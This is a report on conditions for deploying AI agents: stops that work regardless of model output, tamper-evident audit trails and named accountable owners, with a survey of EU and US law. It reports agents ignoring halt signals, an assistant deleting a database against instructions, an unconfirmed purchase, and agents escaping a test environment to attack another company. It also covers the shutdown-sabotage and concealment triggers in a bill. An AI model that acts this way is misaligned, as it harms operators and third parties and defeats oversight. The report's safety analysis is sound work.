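# Deterministic stopping, auditability and assigned responsibility as conditions for deploying AI systems

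## What it means to stop, audit and answer for an AI system

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it use tools and take actions over several steps. Like a chatbot, an agent can mislead the person reading its output, but it can also send emails, delete records or make payments. Companies and regulators have therefore begun to set conditions that an agent must meet before it may act on real accounts. Three conditions recur: someone must be able to stop the agent with certainty, an outsider must be able to establish afterwards what it did, and named people must answer for it.

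These conditions need careful definitions before anyone can check them. Without them, it is unclear whether a stop button that lets one more payment through counts as a stop, or whether a log file that only the developers can read counts as a record. It helps to use one system as an example.

### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, checks whether the shop's refund rules cover the case and, if they do, sends the money back. The agent contains a language model, which on its own only produces text. Software around the model, called the harness, passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. One tool can tell the shop's payment company to refund a card. Another can read and edit the customer database, which holds orders, addresses and earlier refunds.

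When a customer asks for a refund, the harness sends the model the customer's message and the refund rules. The model's reply contains a request to look up the order, so the harness runs the query and puts the result into its next message to the model. The next reply contains a request to refund 40 euros, which the harness either passes to the payment tool or refuses. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues thirty decisions that a harness's code has to make, and treats the model as untrusted throughout, so the model's reply is only a request. This division of labour is important because it lets ordinary code outside the model block its requests.

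An effect is a change an AI system makes outside itself, such as the refund, the confirmation email or the altered database record. There is no effect while the model is still composing its request or the harness is still checking it. The effect happens at the commit point, after which the system can no longer take it back on its own. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) places the commit point for a payment at the request that captures the money, and for an email at the handover for delivery. The shop might still get its 40 euros back by writing to the customer, but that is a separate action and not part of stopping.

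A stop is deterministic if, whatever the model outputs, no effect within a stated scope occurs after a stated time. The shop might promise that no refund from this agent will reach the payment company more than five seconds after the stop command. The stop time is the time from the command to the last effect. The scope matters as much as the time, because if the stop covers the payment tool but not the email tool, customers will keep receiving messages about refunds that never arrive. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that stopping an agent does not necessarily stop the work it has set in motion, so a refund that the agent scheduled for midnight may still go out. We therefore also need the term "safe state" for the condition in which people can leave a stopped system, and the work it was doing, without causing further harm.

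Auditability means the system leaves an audit trail, a time-ordered record from which someone outside the team can reconstruct what the system did and under what authority. Assigned responsibility means the system has an accountable owner, a named person who answers for its outcomes and has the authority to stop it.

### What "deterministic" refers to

Deterministic stopping means that the stop must work whatever the model outputs, and must work within a bounded time. The condition applies to the stop, not to the model's text. Programmers call a program deterministic if it gives identical outputs for identical inputs, which language models in everyday use often don't do. Someone who reads the condition in that sense will wrongly conclude that no agent built on a language model could ever meet it.

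*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) compares stopping that depends on the model's output with stopping that does not. The researchers gave agents built on six different models a signal to halt in the middle of a task. When stopping was left to the agents, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs. Those built on Google's Gemini stopped in all 20 of their runs, while none of the other five models stopped in more than 5 of 20. The researchers then added a small piece of code to the harness that scanned every tool result for the halt signal and ended the loop as soon as it found one. With this code, the agents stopped in all 120 runs, and the code never triggered in 60 control runs without a signal. The paper describes the result as deterministic by construction and counts it as a check on the engineering, not a finding about behaviour. That seems right, because the model gets no further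 turn once the loop has ended, so its output cannot affect whether the agent stops.

The same paper acknowledges that the code stops only the loop it wraps, so an agent that acts by some other route carries on. If the refund agent also has a password for the payment company's website, cutting off the payment tool achieves little. A stop that is independent of the model therefore requires complete mediation, which means that every path to an effect passes through the control that can refuse it.

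Khan's tests use no model. They replace the agent's steps with plain functions and record when each effect occurs relative to the stop. The surrounding software implements the stop, so a model would only add noise to the measurement.

Bounded time matters because the agent keeps acting until the stop takes effect. If it issues a refund every two seconds, a stop that takes a minute lets thirty more through. The US nuclear regulator sets mandatory response times for the digital computers in reactors, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Sometimes the stop itself can't be shortened. Physics fixes the braking time of trains, for example, so regulators limit their speed and set rules on the distance between them (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). The shop can similarly cap refunds per minute, or hold each one for ten minutes before the commit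 point, so that even a slow stop catches most of them.

Repeatable outputs are useful for other reasons, such as letting investigators replay a run, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for a stop. In one measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, they run a task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, and score the agent's consistency on that task as (2p − 1)². The score is 0 when the agent succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails. An agent that pays the same fraudster every time he sends the same message is therefore perfectly consistent by this measure. An agent that chose its refunds at random could still have a deterministic stop, provided the harness always shuts off the payment tool within five seconds.

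### Auditable and explainable

A system is auditable if an outsider can reconstruct and check what it did, and explainable if people can understand why it did it. The refund agent's audit trail might show that at 14:02 the model requested a refund of 40 euros, that the harness compared this with a limit of 50 euros set by a particular manager, and that the payment company accepted the instruction three seconds later. This record would not explain why the model treated the complaint as genuine.

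Deployment should not have to wait for explanations of that kind. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, observe that a language model's written reasoning can be unfaithful to the process that produced its conclusion, even when the conclusion is correct. An audit trail of actions avoids this problem, since the payment company's ledger records the refund whether or not anyone understands the model.

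In its checklist *Using an AI system in production*, the French data protection authority, CNIL, asks whether the operator logs the elements behind a decision, such as the input data, confidence indicators and system version. It asks separately whether those elements can explain a particular decision in retrospect, since a log can satisfy one test without the other. CNIL also wants the log to hold only what is needed to explain the decision, and only for a justified period, which conflicts with an auditor's natural wish to keep everything.

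The definition of auditability must include an outsider who examines the evidence. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, distinguishes ordinary logs labelled as compliance records from evidence designed for auditors, regulators and incident responders. Developers write ordinary logs for their own use in finding bugs, and can usually edit them. If the shop suspects its own refund team, a log that the team can secretly rewrite doesn't help. Audit evidence therefore has to be tamper-evident, which means that a reader can detect later changes, although making them may still be possible.

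### Doing the work, answering for it, paying for it

"Responsible" can mean at least three things in ordinary English. An engineer is responsible for keeping the payment tool running because that is her job. The head of customer payments is accountable for what the agent does with the shop's money, although he may never have seen the code. If a customer sues, a court decides who is legally liable, which will often be the company, regardless of its organisation chart. Pan and colleagues mention an airline chatbot that gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. In that case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the passenger's dispute was with the airline because a chatbot cannot be sued.

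Accountability is the relation that matters for deployment, and it takes more than naming someone in a document. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for an identifiable person with defined authority, rather than a committee or a job title, whom others can later ask why a decision was made. The paper calls being open to such questions answerability, and a good record secures it. Accountability also requires that the answer can lead to consequences, such as a correction, compensation or a sanction.

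Naming a single owner may mostly supply a scapegoat. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognize this risk and would have reviewers judge the owner's decision, including what evidence the owner had and how they dealt with warnings, not just the outcome. That helps, but I think the definition of an accountable owner gives stronger protection, because it excludes anyone who cannot stop the system, even if their name is on the forms.

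Responsibility also spreads across companies. The provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it under its own authority. Here the shop is the deployer, and it may well have bought the agent from someone else. The US telecommunications agency NTIA held in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that both should be accountable according to their roles, because developers have privileged knowledge of the system and the context of deployment shapes its actual impact. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that under current governance instruments responsibility attaches to a named natural or legal person and never to the system. A company is a legal person, so its name alone could satisfy such an instrument, but the condition in this report requires a human being.

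### Why a good average is not enough

Accuracy is a matter of degree. An agent that decides 97% of refund cases correctly is better than one that decides 95% correctly, and a shop can weigh the remaining errors against the wages it saves. This trade-off doesn't apply to having a way to stop the agent, a record of what it did and a person who answers for it, because these exist for the runs that go wrong.

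If the agent handles 2,000 refunds a day and gets 99.9% of them right, it makes two wrong refunds a day on average. The percentage doesn't show whether each mistake costs the shop ten euros or one of them refunds a customer's entire order history. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat safety violations as hard constraints, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still score well on average. They also cite two incidents involving agents that had looked capable in internal assessments. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

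The same researchers found that reliability improved only slightly across 15 models and 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose. Newer models may well do better, but a higher average doesn't guarantee how a system will behave in a particular case.

Testing cannot close the gap either. If an agent passes n independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate p could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence (from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05). Three thousand clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of one in a thousand, which would mean two failures a day for this shop. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean tests. The calculation also assumes that the test messages resemble real ones, but customers write whatever they like, and some write to deceive. Pan and colleagues warn that the evidence holds only for the exact configuration tested, so a new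 prompt or model version requires retesting the affected parts.

A stop is easier to test because it doesn't have to interpret the customers' messages. The command to cut off the payment tool can arrive before the commit point, during the payment request or after it, with one refund under way or several. Engineers can list these fairly few situations and test them. They may still miss a path or an odd network fault, so passing the tests is strong evidence that the stop works, but not proof.

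Joshi scored his own harness by this strict rule, failing an item if any tested part of it failed. Of thirty items, 11 held, 14 did not and 5 were untested. The harness passed its tests for the central stopping requirement, that no new tool call or model request follows a stop, but the stopping item as a whole failed, which an average would have hidden. Joshi built the harness and was the only rater, so the results provide little evidence about other harnesses, but the scoring rule is the appropriate one.

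Setting the threshold for a stop requires judgment. Five seconds may suit a refund agent but be far too slow for a trading system, and people can reasonably disagree about such numbers. Once they have agreed on one, the stop either meets it or doesn't. An agent could meet all three conditions and still repeatedly refund the wrong people. The conditions limit how long this goes on and determine who has to deal with it, but they don't make the agent better at deciding refunds.

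### How the conditions depend on one another

Early one morning in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, although there was a marked stop button nearby. The man died ten days later. The button worked and anyone was allowed to press it, but no one in particular was responsible for doing so.

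Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, of which he kept 1,213. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, people mostly lacked the authority to stop economic and informational harms, and the technical means to stop physical harms and agents. Automated coding is imprecise, but the split is suggestive. A refund agent is an agent whose likely harms are economic, so its deployer should worry about both authority and technical means.

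An owner with authority and a working switch still has to know when to use it, and nobody can watch 2,000 refunds a day. A trace is of little use as a trigger for stopping the system if nobody can interpret it in time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

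The record also shows what has to be stopped. *Safe AI Evaluation* proposes a shutdown controller that goes through the records of everything an agent has started or delegated, cancels the tasks, disables the schedules and revokes access. If the records are incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated work as well. The agents must not be able to alter these records.

The record is also needed to check that a stop worked. Joshi notes that if the harness doesn't store why a run ended, a completed run looks the same as a failed one. The shop's best evidence is the payment company's ledger, which sits outside the harness. In a stop drill, someone orders a working system to stop, as a rehearsed test, and checks the result from outside. The shop does this by comparing the time of its command with the time of the last refund in the ledger. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard the authority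 to stop as "a claim, not a fact" without an exercise of this kind.

### Where the conditions come from

These requirements predate AI. Perez notes that in 1893 the US Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed. International standards now cover emergency stop buttons on machines and include categories for different kinds of stop.

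Audit trails come from finance, where bookkeepers record entries so that someone outside the business can follow a payment from the order to the ledger. A related principle in computer security is that a system that cannot prevent a break-in should at least record it reliably. Tallam traces this principle to the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder.

Before a rocket launch, named people at every station answer in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. Software operations teams hold readiness reviews before a release. Australian government agencies must do something similar for AI under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 35*, which calls for verifying the readiness of the entire system, including code, model, data and related components.

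The closest thing to a modern statement of all three conditions is a list of ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, which came out of an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026:

- least privilege: the agent has only the permissions its current task requires
- traceable identity: others can tell which agent acted, on whose behalf and with what authorisation
- auditability: authorised parties can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions
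- validated deployment: the criteria for release match the agent's autonomy, its capabilities and the sensitivity of its setting
- adversarial resilience: the system can withstand, detect and recover from attacks
- multi-agent stability: the system resists failures that arise from agents interacting
- runtime assurance: the running agent keeps the properties that its testers validated
- interruptibility: people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent's actions, and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so
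- legibility: people can understand how the agent arrived at its decisions
- human oversight: people make decisions at defined points, depending on the risk and on whether anyone can reverse the action

The principles include auditability almost word for word and treat legibility separately, which matches the distinction between auditable and explainable. Interruptibility is broader than a deterministic stop because it includes redirecting and reversing, but it is also looser because it has no time limit. Assigned responsibility is the poorest match. Traceable identity establishes which agent acted and for whom, and the guidance with each principle divides tasks among developers, deployers and others, but no principle requires a named person who answers for the outcome. Tallam's architecture has a similar gap. It combines interruption, tamper-evident evidence and a record of whose authority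 the agent acted on, but the person who delegated that authority need not be the one who answers for the result.

No standard appears to name exactly these three conditions. Even on stopping alone, only seven of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed contain binding requirements, and none of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when the system may start again.

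## What laws and official guidance require

The European Union has enacted duties to stop, log and oversee certain AI systems, but the first of these duties apply only from December 2027. In the United States, Congress is considering several bills on controlling AI systems but has passed none. The EU rules and the US bills mostly require a way to stop the system, but do not specify how fast it must work or who checks that it does.

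Few of these laws and guidelines would bind the online shop directly. European legislators chose to regulate AI by its use, while the sponsors of the main American bill chose to regulate it by the size of the model and its developer. Neither approach covers a refund agent. The shop still has to know the rules, because they may apply to the model it builds on or to the next agent it buys.

### The EU AI Act

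The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties on stopping and logging for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure, and AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. A shop's use of an agent to refund a broken kettle is not listed. If the shop bought an agent to sort job applications, however, that agent would normally be high-risk and the shop would have a deployer's duties.

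These duties were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026 and to the regulated products in August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider builds the means of oversight into the system or specifies what the deployer must put in place.

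The reference to a safe state is useful because it rules out simply cutting the power. But the Act doesn't define a safe state or set a stop time, and its requirement that overseers be able to interrupt the system applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider whose system takes a second to stop and one whose system takes ten minutes could both argue that they comply.

Article 9 requires providers to test a system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance. Such thresholds are better suited to measuring an error rate than to testing a stop that must work every time. Providers can add a stop drill to their tests, but neither article requires one.

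Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and deployer need in order to monitor the system. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Other providers must decide for themselves which events are relevant. A log from a shop's recruiting agent might hold every applicant's score but not the name of the manager who set the cut-off, so an auditor could not tell from it on whose authority the agent rejected people.

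Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Who holds the logs depends on where the agent runs. If the provider hosts it, the deployer may have very little to keep and should settle in the contract how it gets access. Authorities can obtain logs from the provider on a reasoned request, but the logging articles don't require the logs to be tamper-evident.

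Article 26 also comes closest to requiring an accountable owner. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. An overseer who needs a superior's permission to stop the system arguably lacks that authority. But the overseer need not be the person who answers for the agent's results. A junior employee could easily oversee the agent while a distant director answers for its results. Article 17 requires providers to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff, though a list of job titles would probably satisfy it.

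Deployers must suspend a system and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty is separate from the technical stop, and an agent that only loses the shop's money would not trigger it. Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

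Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, for standards on subjects including logging and human oversight. They missed the original deadline in 2025, and the Commission gave the lack of standards as a reason for postponing the duties. One draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Unless a standard sets a stop time, each provider has to choose its own and be ready to defend it.

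### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed shutdown bill in Congress. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill's sponsors argue that no law requires developers of the most powerful models to keep a working means of intervening. They also want a clear legal basis for the government to step in. According to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department had to make awkward use of an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

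The bill would apply to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would cover companies that operate such a system or a product containing one, offer the technology to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the thresholds could change.

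Covered companies would need the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running the trained model to produce outputs
- end users' access to the system
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary considers a risk
- shut the system down

In the draft bill that Lieu posted, the Secretary only has to consider requiring intermediate measures, such as disabling individual capabilities or throttling a system, which slows it without stopping it. Summaries of the bill often present such measures as requirements. Anadolu Agency's explainer *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists reducing computing power and disabling individual capabilities among the abilities that companies would have to maintain, and Lieu's office also describes throttling as a requirement. The Secretary must also consider whether to require moving dependent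 operations to a backup or an earlier version of the system. This might keep the shop's refunds going, but with a model that the shop may never have tested.

All four mandatory capabilities act on the model or on access to it, so a refund the agent has already scheduled could still go out. The shop would not be a covered company and would have no duties under the bill, even if its agent ran on a covered model. It would still need a safe state in case an emergency elsewhere cut off its access to the model.

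### How a shutdown order would work

The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the incident. Anadolu Agency points out that the government would get neither its own switch nor access to the developers' servers, so the company would have to carry out the order.

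Before giving one, the Secretary has to determine that a covered incident has occurred. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose endorsement the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu published, described the power as applying when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The text is narrower in one way and wider in another, because a risk alone would not justify an order, but some of the qualifying incidents involve no harm at all. The draft before the US House of Representatives has four kinds of incident, all of which must happen outside structured testing:

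- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

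The bill gives examples of a loss of control, including a system that alters its safety restrictions or gains access to its own model weights (the model's learned numbers) without authorisation. But the definition isn't limited to these examples and sets no minimum harm. If a refund agent running on a covered model had learned to please customers rather than apply the shop's rules, it would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal. The proportionality requirement should prevent a national shutdown over a few improper refunds, though it leaves much to the Secretary's judgment. The bill also has a trigger for concealed intentions, which an audit trail of actions may not establish.

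After an order, the company must preserve the model weights and telemetry (technical data generated by the running system), notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials must then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't decide within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue.

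The outside verification is a strength, because a company's own confirmation proves little, but it comes only after an emergency. The bill requires no advance test of the shutdown capability and sets no numerical time limit for stopping. The phrase "as soon as practicable" applies to preserving data, notifying users and confirming compliance, but not expressly to the shutdown. The Secretary could set a deadline in an order or in the rules due within 90 days of enactment. CISA has 180 days to publish its voluntary shutdown standards, so companies might have to have the capability before the agency has described a good one.

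Violations could cost up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders. However, a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this exception could excuse a switch that fails the first time the government orders its use, because a company that never rehearses would only discover the defect then. A mandatory stop drill would close most of this gap.

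The bill does less for auditability and assigned responsibility. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days, but they would have no general duty to keep an audit trail and would have to preserve data only when ordered to. Nonpublic information they submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the outsiders able to examine the evidence would mostly be officials. The bill places all duties on companies and doesn't require them to name a person with authority to stop the system.

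### Whether the bill covers the incident behind it

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast, in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), questions whether it would have applied to the attack. The bill covers technology that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, but the attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released and began in an internal evaluation.

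A defender could reply that an agent that has broken out of its test environment is no longer being tested. The bill's definition of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, requires a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill has no such definition for "other structured testing". The reply also doesn't address the fact that the model was unreleased, so a court might accept the argument about testing and still find that the system was not covered. Legislators who want to cover such cases would do better to include internal use explicitly.

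The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. If that fails, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. They should then be in a stronger position, because Democrats won both chambers in November and House Democrats have since elected Lieu to chair their caucus. Moran will co-chair a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

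### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler rule. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to equip it with a kill switch, and would make the companies rather than the government responsible for using it. Under Lieu's approach, companies also operate the switch, but the government can order them to use it.

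On 16 September 2026 Kennedy sought unanimous consent for his AI kill switch bill, a shortcut that any single senator can block. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (A News, 2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, which prevented quick passage without settling the bill's merits. Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for prescription analysis. He offered a bipartisan study committee instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. A day before the request, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected no movement on this bill or on two other AI bills, from Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley.

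Paul's worry about breadth applies less to Lieu's bill, because its thresholds of $100 million and $500 million exclude most software companies. But they also exempt a small company from the duty even if its agent is dangerous.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is more relevant to a company like the shop because it concerns organisations with agents running on their networks. The bill, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for controlling AI agents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), the standards would show organisations how to keep a continuous inventory of their agents, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them in real time, and revoke their access or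 block their actions at any time. The bill reportedly also provides for tamper-proof logs of agents' actions.

An inventory matters because a company cannot stop an agent it doesn't know about. Employees can start agents, and vendors can embed them in software the company already uses. If the shop's accounting package contained a second agent that could issue credits, a stop covering only the refund agent would not provide complete mediation of payments.

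Gottheimer's bill would require federal agencies and their contractors to build its safeguards into how they buy and deploy AI agents. For everyone else, the standards would be guidance. The sponsor's summary sets no time limit for stopping an agent, and verifying who operates one may reveal only a company's name. Gottheimer's office says the bill was introduced on 9 September 2026, although Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) had said it would be introduced on 3 September. No vote has been reported since.

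Gottheimer and Lawler went further on 10 November with the American AI Security Act, which would make a government review a condition of deployment. Under the bill, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes it, developers of covered models would give the National Security Agency access before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to implement its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with deployment.

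This timetable protects developers from indefinite delay, but it could also let a model reach the public because its reviewers were short of staff. The review would examine whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but a model could pass without anyone checking that its developer can stop it. The bill is now with two House committees. Developers can currently choose whether to give the government early access, because President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides only for a voluntary framework and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

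### State rules and federal preemption

Some states have acted without waiting for Congress. Illinois will require annual independent audits starting in 2028. In September 2026, California's governor issued an executive order on emergency shutoffs. Such orders ordinarily direct the state's own agencies, so this one might not impose new duties on private companies, but the agencies' actions could still affect them.

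Congress could still override some state rules. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan has since outlined a version that would preserve more protective state laws, and that Lieu would reject any bill that bars states from exceeding federal standards. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, Trahan's version would also require audits covering recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop further AI while people do little of the work. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

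This dispute may matter more for auditability than the kill-switch bills. An annual independent audit examines a company in ordinary times, when it may still be able to repair a poor record, whereas Lieu's bill provides for outside verification only after a shutdown order.

### Guidance without legal force

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations of any size. Its item on stopping, MANAGE 2.4, recommends mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. It also recommends that organisations assign responsibility for applying these mechanisms and make sure the people concerned understand that responsibility. It therefore covers both authority and technical means, whose absence explained most of the unstopped harms that Perez studied.

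The playbook that accompanies the framework also suggests that organisations set the incident thresholds at which they will deactivate a system, work out what else depends on it, preserve material for forensic and legal review, and set criteria for redeploying it. In some respects this is more complete than the binding texts. Staff who followed these steps would know in advance how many refunds paid on forged photographs of broken kettles justify stopping the refund agent, and what has to change before the agent handles money again. However, the playbook item sets no time limit for stopping a system, and a company can claim to follow the framework without anyone checking.

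Singapore's government issued a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, which is also voluntary. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and that they define significant checkpoints at which a human must approve an action. The shop could, for example, require a manager's approval for refunds above 200 euros. Requiring approval before the commit point can prevent a wrong refund without anyone having to stop the agent in time, but it protects the shop only if the manager has time to look at the case. In China, the standards committee TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, whose principles include preventing loss of control.

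### The texts compared

In the table, "capability only" means that a text requires or recommends a way to stop the system but sets no time limit or specific test for the stop. The entries for the Emergency Button and Stop Rogue bills are based on their sponsors' public descriptions.

| Text | Force and date | Stopping | Record | Responsible people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Stop button or similar procedure, with a halt in a safe state; **capability only** | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months; no express duty to make them tamper-evident | Deployer assigns overseers with competence and authority |
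| AI Kill Switch Act, before the US House of Representatives | Bill in committee; large developers | Stop inference, end or suspend access, shut down; **capability only**, with official verification after an order | Incident report within 15 days; data preserved after an order | Duties fall on the company; no named person |
| AI Emergency Button Act, as described by A News | Bill; Senate blocked fast-track passage on 16 September 2026 | Kill switch in advanced models; **capability only** | Not described | The company decides on activation |
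| Stop Rogue AI Act, as described by the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer | Bill; duties for federal agencies and contractors, guidance for others | Revoke an agent's access or actions at any time; **capability only** | Inventory of agents and real-time monitoring | Verified builder and operator; no named person |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary since January 2023 | Mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate; **capability only** | Playbook suggests preserving material for forensic review | Organisation assigns responsibility for deactivation |

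## Deciding what must stop, how fast and in what state

None of the laws and guidelines compared above sets a stop time or defines a safe state, so deployers have to write their own stop requirement. A testable requirement names the activity that must end, the state it must end in, the event that triggers the stop and the longest time the stop may take. An examiner can then order a stop and compare the result with what the deployer wrote. "We can shut the agent down at any time" is a poor requirement because no test result would clearly contradict it.

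### What has to stop

The narrowest stop blocks a single action, such as a refund to an account that looks fraudulent. Wider stops end one running agent, all agents of the same kind, or every use of a model. How much to stop depends on the fault. If one customer has tricked a shop's refund agent, ending that conversation is enough. If someone has entered the refund rules wrongly, every copy of the agent will make the same mistake, so the shop has to stop them all. A flaw in the model could also affect the assistant that drafts the shop's emails, so the shop may have to stop every use of the model.

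Deployers need the narrow stops as well as the widest one, because otherwise they have to switch everything off for any fault. Anthropic had this problem in June 2026, when the export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered only foreign nationals. Perez recounts that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Trading firms have finer tools. The software described in CQG's *Emergency Controls* lets a firm cancel its waiting orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm. It requires confirmation first, which takes a few seconds but may prevent someone from cancelling the wrong customer's orders.

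Besides the refunds scheduled for midnight, other work can continue after the agent stops. The agent may have assigned a second agent to examine photographs of broken goods and launched a program that sends confirmation emails. There may also be a watchdog, a program that checks for a signal from the agent every minute and starts a new copy if none arrives, so stopping the agent would cause it to restart.

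In the coordinated shutdown that *Safe AI Evaluation* proposes, the order of the steps therefore matters. In the shop, the shutdown might go as follows:

1. Disable the watchdog and any other task that starts when the agent goes quiet.
2. If a service has to keep running, let a trusted replacement take over.
3. Stop the agent, the photograph checks and the email program, cancel the midnight refunds, and revoke the access that these tasks used.
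4. Disable saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work, and find out whether other agents have already acted on them.
5. Have an independent verifier look for running processes, pending tasks and access that still works.

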